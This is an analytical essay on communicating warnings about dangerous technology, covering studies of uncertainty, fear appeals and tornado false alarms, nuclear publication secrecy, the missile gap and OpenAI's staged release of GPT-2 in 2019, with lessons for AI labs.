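
The experiments did not compare numbers and words quite fairly, because the range showed readers how large the uncertainty was and the sentence did not. They are therefore stronger evidence against vagueness than against words as such. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in earlier American studies between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

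Information about a vaccine, unlike unemployment figures, bears on a decision the reader has to make. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague information about a vaccine or open accounts of its good or bad features. Disclosing the drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and made people more willing to believe conspiracy theories.

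Michael Bang Petersen called the hesitancy that openness produces "reason-based" in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Someone who declines a vaccine because of a disclosed side effect has a specific worry that a doctor can discuss, but it is harder to answer someone who suspects that the authorities are hiding something. This is a plausible defence of openness, although people who hesitate for good reasons can still fall ill during an epidemic.

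Admitting uncertainty is supposed to protect trust later, when bad news arrives. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, describes a test of this by Batteux and colleagues. A government representative described a vaccine's effectiveness to 328 British adults with either certainty or uncertainty, and the participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than stated. Those who had heard the confident version lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their willingness to be vaccinated also fell more. The British beef case followed the same pattern, although the public there was reassured for years and the experiment took one sitting.

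It is less clear that keeping people's trust makes them follow advice. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, published in December 2025, reports an experiment with people in Germany who had not yet been vaccinated against COVID-19. The researchers showed them real statements by scientists that had later proved mostly right or mostly wrong. In a pretest, the choice of statements had changed trust in science by a substantial 0.74 standard deviations, but the researchers found no evidence that trust changed people's intentions to protect themselves. Perhaps people who were still unvaccinated had already made up their minds. Even so, the result undermines the common assumption that any gain in trust leads people to comply.

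Being open about doubt can also mislead people when there is little doubt. In 2025 the CDC changed its website from saying that vaccines do not cause autism to stressing that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read either the old or the new text. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less.

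This is compatible with the case for openness because the evidence behind the messages differed. Vaccines do have side effects, and unemployment figures do have margins of error. But decades of research had found no link between vaccines and autism, so the new text exaggerated the doubt. Likewise, when an AI lab announces that it cannot rule out a danger, readers need to know whether it searched thoroughly and found nothing or its tests were too weak to give an answer.

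### Whether fear makes people act

Sandman's advice to raise outrage about serious hazards assumes that upset people will do something useful. Psychologists call a message that tries to achieve this a fear appeal. According to the leading theory, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises, people's response depends on how serious they think the threat is to them, and on whether they think the recommended action works and they can carry it out. People who find the threat serious try to control the danger if they see a feasible action. If they don't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* notes that the psychologists Janis and Feshbach observed such defensive reactions as early as 1953, including hostility towards the person giving the warning.

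*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the message included efficacy information, and the analysis identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Kok and colleagues were not persuaded and maintained that fear works only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

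Part of the disagreement is about whether a fear appeal works if it changes people's intentions but not their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people had the vaccine.

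Describing the benefits of a precaution may sometimes persuade people more than frightening them. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a pooled analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing infection were more persuasive than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. This is compatible with the findings of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who compared frightening messages with less frightening ones or with none, rather than with descriptions of benefits.

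The closest evidence on warnings about AI hacking comes from computer security. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with almost 1,500 people, some of whom saw a prominent warning about a serious threat. The type of warning affected people's fear and their intention to take precautions, but it accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in each. It made no significant difference to how vulnerable they felt. A more alarming headline about AI hacking would therefore probably persuade few more people to update their software.

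### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

After 1976, Neustadt and Fineberg expected critics to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed a programme. A single episode can't show how the public responds to repeated false alarms. Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place.

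Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the country between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, they found that residents did not know how often their local warnings were false, and that the local rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter.

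Deaths are harder evidence than survey answers, so the danger of crying wolf is probably real. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the statistics miss, and people can hardly react to a false alarm rate they don't know. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested directly whether false alarms make people ignore advice. Participants had to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly fewer false alarms did not make them follow the advice significantly more often. Adding the probability of frost did, and a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of frost is not a false alarm just because the night stays mild.

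A lab's warning about software flaws is harder to judge than a tornado warning, because a month without attacks may mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. Unless the lab says in advance what it expects to happen and by when, sceptics will count the quiet month as a false alarm and the lab will count it as a success.

### When the company giving the warning sells the product

Most of these messages came from health agencies and statisticians, who do not sell what they describe. Officials who admit that a vaccine has side effects make their own job harder, which gives people a reason to believe them. But a lab that announces its model can break into computers also tells customers that the model is good at programming. Petersen and colleagues' finding that openness raises trust therefore applies best to disclosures that embarrass a lab, such as a safeguard that failed or a danger that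 staff missed before release. It is much weaker evidence that people will trust a lab more for describing an impressive and frightening ability.

People notice commercial motives. *Understanding HPV vaccination communication needs of parents of Turkish and Moroccan origin* reports interviews in the Netherlands in which some parents doubted official vaccine information because they saw ties to the government or to industry. One mother thought that most of it was "just about money". *Trust is the common denominator for COVID-19 vaccine acceptance* found that people in Britain considered openness by commercial vaccine makers critical to their confidence. But people who say they want openness from a company may not believe a company that provides it, so a lab may still need an outsider like Denton to confirm the important claims.

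Nearly everyone who reads a vaccine message can also do the one thing it recommends. Ordinary readers can't do anything comparable about a warning that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. The public should still learn of the danger, but a vivid description of an outbreak would frighten people without giving them a way to respond.

The numerical advice transfers more easily, but Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts, such as how many people are out of work. A model's success rate in a hacking test is also a present fact, and a lab can give it with a range. The chance that criminals will cause a disaster within a year is a forecast, which rests on much weaker evidence. The lab should estimate separately whether the model can carry out an attack, whether attackers will get access to it or to something similar, and how much damage would follow.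 Otherwise a reader may do what Mathews did and treat a catastrophe as certain when it depends on several uncertain steps.

A lab can also prepare for mistaken blame like that in Pittsburgh. Criminals break into company networks every day without help from a new model, and after a public warning people will attribute some of those break-ins to AI. Publishing the usual rate of break-ins beforehand would give reporters a baseline for judging later incidents.

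None of these studies included a competitor among the readers, so they can help a lab word a warning but don't show whether a rival will speed up after reading it.

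## Nuclear secrecy and the missile gap: how silence and boasting both moved rivals

Physicists and governments in the nuclear arms race had to assume that rivals were reading whatever they published. In 1939 a small group of scientists tried and failed to keep fission research out of print. They succeeded a year later, but a Soviet physicist noticed that the papers had stopped. In the late 1950s Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a missile force he did not have, and American officials planned against the force he described.

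### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

A uranium atom releases energy when it splits, or fissions. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, it starts a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, but his British colleagues found scientific secrecy alien. In January 1939, in New York, he learned that scientists in Europe had discovered uranium fission.

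In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

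On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioned that he was working on fission, and said nothing about secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

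The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but were holding back their papers. On 31 March Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Authors would also send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark during the delay. Two leading British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

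Joliot-Curie refused, replying that the plan came too late because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. That report concerned stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction, but a later release from the same service wrongly implied that the Americans had beaten the French to their discovery. Joliot-Curie's team also believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that anyone could stop circulated manuscripts from reaching Germany. They also could not believe that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. Weart thought they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

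On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists wrote to the War Office. Official research followed in both countries. Weart suspected that the paper also prompted Soviet scientists to write to their academy, though the evidence for that is weaker.

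The French paper clearly helped to start those programmes, but it is harder to say how long silence would have delayed them. The discovery of fission was already public, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, found that the prospect of a terribly destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939.

### The silence of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but their American colleagues mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on nuclear reactors and suggested paying young physicists who kept their results secret, because they were giving up a chance to build their reputations. The government committee on uranium did almost nothing, and an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

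Their most valuable secret was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor of the kind they were planning, and which must not absorb many of them. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, made the discovery in the spring of 1940. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the result, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him too. Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough. The German mistake is well documented, but Weart was speculating when he wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

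In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step on the route to plutonium without realising its importance for a bomb, and scientists as far away as Britain protested angrily. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. He told them he expected withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, American research on fission had almost disappeared from print. Joliot-Curie had rejected a similar plan, but by now German troops were overrunning France and everyone saw the danger.

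### What the missing papers told Moscow

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He later noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb. Officials and senior physicists ignored his letters, so in 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The Americans had also not responded to Flerov's own discovery. In a passage quoted by the science bookseller Ptak, Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet project's scientific director, recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had a bomb project.

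*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) found that Flerov's letter to Stalin, often said to have started the Soviet bomb project, was not decisive. A Soviet agent in London had reported in September 1941 that British officials thought a bomb possible within two years, and the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent Stalin a summary of such intelligence in March 1942. Flerov did not write to Stalin until April, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's research published in The New York Review of Books. Stalin's government set up the project in February 1943.

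The missing papers probably mattered more to Soviet intelligence. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran its scientific department, noticed their absence too and drew the same conclusion. He told officers in America, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the uranium research was taking place.

Silence gave the project away because American physicists had previously published so much. Suppose Flerov had thought there was a one in five chance of a secret American project, and that the fission papers were ten times as likely to stop if there was one as if there wasn't. After seeing them stop, he should have put the chance at about 71 per cent. But the war could also explain the silence, since physicists everywhere were moving to other military work. If the papers were therefore only twice as likely to stop with a secret project as without one, the chance would have risen only to one in three. If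 the Americans had never published on fission, he would have learned nothing from their silence.

The gap in publications revealed that a project probably existed, but not how to build a bomb. Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon as a moderator, and the Germans had no published figure to correct their faulty measurement of it. So secrecy can slow a rival even after it has guessed what the secret is about.

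### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it from the physicist Henry Smyth. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* described the laboratories and factories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, explained fission and chain reactions, and identified which methods of making bomb material had worked. It even recounted Joliot-Curie's refusal.

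The historian Alex Wellerstein sees a tension between openness and secrecy in the report, according to the Nuclear Museum. The project's scientists wanted citizens of a democracy to have the basic facts about the weapon. The army wanted to set limits on what anyone could say, so that nobody would have an excuse to reveal more. Groves thought newspapers would soon work out the general picture and that only the details needed protection. Critics objected that the general picture was more useful, because a country that knew which methods had succeeded could discover the details for itself.

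Soviet publishers quickly issued a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found evidence that someone had compared the American editions line by line. The first edition said that unexpected by-products of fission had almost stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Princeton University Press edition, published a month later, omitted that sentence, but the Russian version included it. The deletion had shown anyone who compared the editions which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

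It is hard to say how much time the report saved Soviet scientists. The New York Review of Books concluded that they benefited from knowing a bomb would work, and that both secret and public information helped them choose between methods. Hiroshima had already shown them that a bomb would work, and Stalin ordered a crash programme immediately afterwards. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the report came out. They still checked everything themselves, because they could not be sure Fuchs was reliable. They would have depended on the report more without him. It probably helped them most as a public guide that they could compare with the stolen material and show to engineers who had no access to that material.

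### Khrushchev's missiles and the American estimates

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but Khrushchev then claimed far more, announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs.

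American intelligence analysts accepted the claim about mass production as fact, according to the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). The table compares American agencies' forecasts from early 1960 with the number of launchers later analysis found.

| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
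| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

These forecasts fed fears of a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in ICBMs. Khrushchev's boasts explain only part of the error. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, so the analysts expected them to deploy it widely. But it was a poor weapon because it needed huge support facilities and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates of the ICBM programme.

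Roland Inlow, one of the analysts, calculated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody had found a single operational launch site outside the test range. Flerov had been able to draw a conclusion from missing papers because he could read the journals. But American spy planes had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were in those areas.

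Some people who believed in the gap also stood to gain from it. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from an exaggerated threat. Politicians opposed to President Eisenhower, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap against him. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintained that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

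Bird and Bird report that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest. Khrushchev's claim of mass production came too late to have started this build-up. The claim probably helped to sustain it, but nobody can separate its effect from that of a satellite people could see.

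In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that Khrushchev's missile force barely existed. It took photographs from the new Corona satellites to convince nearly everyone, and in September U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records that the Air Force still thought about 50 likely.

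### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the United States did not have to believe "the Kremlin boasts". He said that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be an act of self-destruction, as quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*. President Kennedy had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric said in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that he had wanted to deter Moscow from threatening Western access to Berlin and to persuade America's allies to accept its new military strategy.

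A year later, the United States discovered that Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Some historians link the deployment to Gilpatric's speech. Khrushchev could act as if he had parity while Washington believed in the missile gap, but Gilpatric publicly took that advantage away. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America from its own territory, but the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* credited it with a massive capability to attack Europe and other nearby targets. Putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach American cities, was a quick way to make up for the shortage of ICBMs.

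The counterargument is that Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and the American lead would have worried him even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop had already published the new estimate a month before the speech. Khrushchev also had other motives. He said he wanted to prevent another invasion of Cuba like the one the United States had backed in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. The likelihood of another attack is still debated. In a chapter of *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992), James Hershberg asks whether Kennedy planned one.

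The imbalance gave Khrushchev a motive whether or not anyone talked about it. The speech plausibly made him act sooner, because he could no longer hide his weakness while he built more ICBMs, but that is an inference from the timing.

### When a statement deters, provokes or calms

Gilpatric's warning gave Khrushchev a reason not to start a war over Berlin, but no reason to stop building missiles. A statement about capability can deter a rival from a particular act if the rival believes the statement and expects to lose more than it gains by acting. Even then, the statement can make the rival want the same capability.

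Statements provoked rivals when they were believable and the rivals could respond by building something. Joliot-Curie's paper described an experiment that other physicists could understand and extend. Khrushchev's exaggerations were believable because the Soviet Union had tested a real missile, and his secrecy made them more alarming because the Americans could not put an upper limit on the Soviet arsenal.

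Americans became calmer when they could count the launchers themselves. They would have had little reason to believe Khrushchev if he had announced that he had four. The count also reassured them because it showed they were ahead, which gave Khrushchev cause for alarm. An AI lab that corrects an exaggerated claim may therefore calm its rivals, but one that proves it has a large lead may alarm them, however honest it is.

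### Where the comparison with companies fails

Szilard's silence deprived nobody of protection, because a warning would not have helped people prepare a defence against an atomic bomb. A lab that stays silent about a model's hacking ability leaves hospitals and software maintainers exposed to flaws they could have repaired. Secrecy therefore does more harm in AI, at least for dangers with a practical defence.

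Labs also can't deter one another as nuclear powers do. If Anthropic announces a powerful model, OpenAI may lose customers, but it doesn't face destruction. A rival lab can respond much faster than a government that must first build reactors or missile bases, as OpenAI's sudden push on the Navier–Stokes problem showed.

Rivals can test a model once it is released, so an exaggerated claim about it probably won't last as long as belief in the missile gap did. An unreleased model is harder to judge, because competitors may have to rely on the lab's own account, rumours and departing staff.

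A company's silence is usually weaker evidence than the silence Flerov noticed, because companies withhold research for ordinary commercial reasons. But silence becomes stronger evidence if a lab promises a risk report every few months and then misses one. Competitors will wonder what it has found, and formal modeling can show when that suspicion is justified. Marked redactions are more honest than the deletion in the Smyth Report, but like that deletion, they show a rival where to look.

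The nuclear comparison fits rivalry between American and Chinese labs better than rivalry between two American labs. American labs answer to the same government, which can inspect their models in confidence and impose the same precautions on all of them. Washington and Moscow had no shared authority above them, and American and Chinese labs don't either.

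## GPT-2 in 2019: the first model withheld as too dangerous

Eighty years after Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing, OpenAI tried a narrower restraint by publishing its method for a new language model but withholding the model itself. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced this one, GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. It had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening for several coherent paragraphs. Journalists were still citing the decision to withhold it in 2026 when labs called new models dangerous.

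### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI worried that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails.

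OpenAI therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. It released a technical paper and a much weaker version with 124 million parameters.

In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It promised to return to the subject in six months. It also told the public to be more sceptical of text online, but gave them no way to tell real text from fake.

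OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". BetaNews' *Fake news* reported that the model "may be" too dangerous, and quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the lab still needed experiments to find out what such models could do. On 15 February, The Independent ran an article by Cockburn (2019) under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The headline presented the danger as OpenAI's settled conclusion, although the lab had admitted that it did not know what the model could do. Still, such a headline was predictable once OpenAI had refused to release the model because of possible misuse.

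### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had set no timetable in February. In May it named its approach "staged release": giving access to a model in steps, by size or by group of users, while watching for misuse. The lab's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives these dates.

| Month in 2019 | Size of model released | What else OpenAI published |
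|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

Four research institutions studied the larger models before the public could use them. The standard contract barred commercial use and required a progress report every four weeks. Researchers also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Every agreement took detailed negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard arrangement would suit everyone.

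### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, a person selected the more readable stories from the model's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found such stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles.

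Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor, since a spammer would not want to pick every story by hand. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average rating was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant. Many readers could not follow the stories' logic, and one noticed that a story implied America and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. But none suggested in their comments that a machine had written the text.

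OpenAI took the small final gap in credibility as a reason to release the full model. That was a fair inference about the last release, but credibility had risen more with the previous model, which OpenAI released in August, before Kreps and McCain finished the second study. The scores also don't show whether a story changed anyone's mind, or whether a propagandist could have written it as cheaply by hand.

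Software was good at recognising GPT-2's text, but not good enough to rely on. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time, and the lab had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent. If one in every 100 posts on a forum came from GPT-2, and the detector was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but wrongly flag 495 posts by real people. People misusing the model could also evade detection by fine-tuning it (training it further on text of their choice). After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76 per cent.

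Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone was attempting it. OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of attempts. It found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no one clearly sharing malicious code, and the people involved seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The warning seems to have briefly drawn the interest of the people OpenAI was trying to hinder. The lab conceded that it could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing.

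### The students who rebuilt it

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students made two of the best-known attempts.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 trying to replicate GPT-2, using computing power that Google provided free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI staff and other researchers, he decided to withhold it. He still stood by most of his arguments for release, but he now thought that researchers should learn to respect each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. He gave up less than he had expected, because his model turned out to be far worse than OpenAI's, as he reported in his *Addendum*. On one standard test of predicting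 text, where a lower score is better, his model scored 43.79 and OpenAI's scored 18.67. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released.

Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did better. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a full-sized model, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests. They adapted another lab's code and estimated that the computing, which Google again provided, cost $50,000. OpenAI's policy had therefore kept a comparable model from the public for about six months, not nine. The copy of the training data that the students assembled outlasted the model and was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*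 (2023).

Training a model of GPT-2's standard now costs far less than it did in 2019. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in January 2026 that it can be done in three hours for about $73. The article puts the 2019 cost at $43,000, nearly 600 times as much. When costs fall this fast, withholding a model can delay others from training their own but can't stop them.

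Withholding GPT-2 may even have hurried some rivals. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that he suspected fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". That is plausible, but a public release would also have made replicas unnecessary, so fewer replicas would not have meant that the technology spread more slowly. The students who replicated GPT-2 were also not trying to overtake OpenAI. Nvidia, which trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, is a more likely example of a rival, but there is no sign that the warning prompted it. Some labs copied OpenAI's caution instead. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models.

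### What the critics said

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic reaction was "largely (but not exclusively) negative" (Howard, 2019). Some researchers complained that the model was nothing special and did not deserve the coverage. Others thought OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a field split over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a stunt.

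Outsiders could not determine why OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI got enormous attention, and its announcement invited readers to apply for jobs. But a lab that wanted only attention would have had little reason to publicize its own doubts or spend nine months studying misuse.

Critics also objected that OpenAI was denying other researchers access. The GROVER paper argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, so withholding it would weaken the defenders. OpenAI's own tests partly contradicted this, because a detector it built on a different model, RoBERTa, worked better than one of similar size built on GPT-2. That detector still had to be trained on samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 of these per model and setting in May. A lab can therefore give defenders some of what they need without releasing the model. But other researchers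 still could not check OpenAI's claims about the full version, and the Brown students wrote that they had repeatedly tried and failed to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions.

The danger was also speculative. Some critics compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made it easier to forge pictures. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Clark later accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that OpenAI had tested whether people believed synthetic news, but had run no experiments to support its warning about online impersonation.

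OpenAI said it was testing a norm before the stakes rose. It expected AI researchers to need rules for publishing dangerous work, as biologists and computer security specialists already did, and it wanted them to practise early. Other labs released larger models in the autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". This is a coherent reason for withholding a fairly weak model, but the public took the decision as a warning rather than as practice.

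*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended staged release after the argument over GPT-2, although the method depends on keeping the model secure between stages. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the model leaked 12 days after the company first let people use it online.

### Whether the warning was wrong

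No visible wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to warn. It had said only that misuse was possible, and its monitoring could have missed misuse by a careful government. According to Clark, all the misuses on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, though mostly much later and with much better systems. OpenAI was therefore roughly right about how people would use language models, but wrong about the timing. Clark thought the most disruptive use was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI's list had left out.

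OpenAI had reason for some caution in February 2019. It had fluent samples, a demonstration that GPT-2 could write product reviews to order, and little idea of what else the model could do. The nine-month delay hindered other researchers only slightly. But OpenAI explained the experiment poorly. It never said in advance what result would lead it to withhold the full model, so when it released the model in November, outsiders could not tell whether it had completed a test or backed down. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) used the words "It's out now" to announce the final release.

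### The standard comparison

If false alarms weaken later warnings, as the tornado research suggests, a warning that people merely remember as false could have the same effect. People came to remember the GPT-2 warning that way. Within about a day of Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the user surprisetalk posted Slate's 2019 story about GPT-2 on the technology forum Hacker News. One commenter asked for a compilation of similar moments from OpenAI's history.

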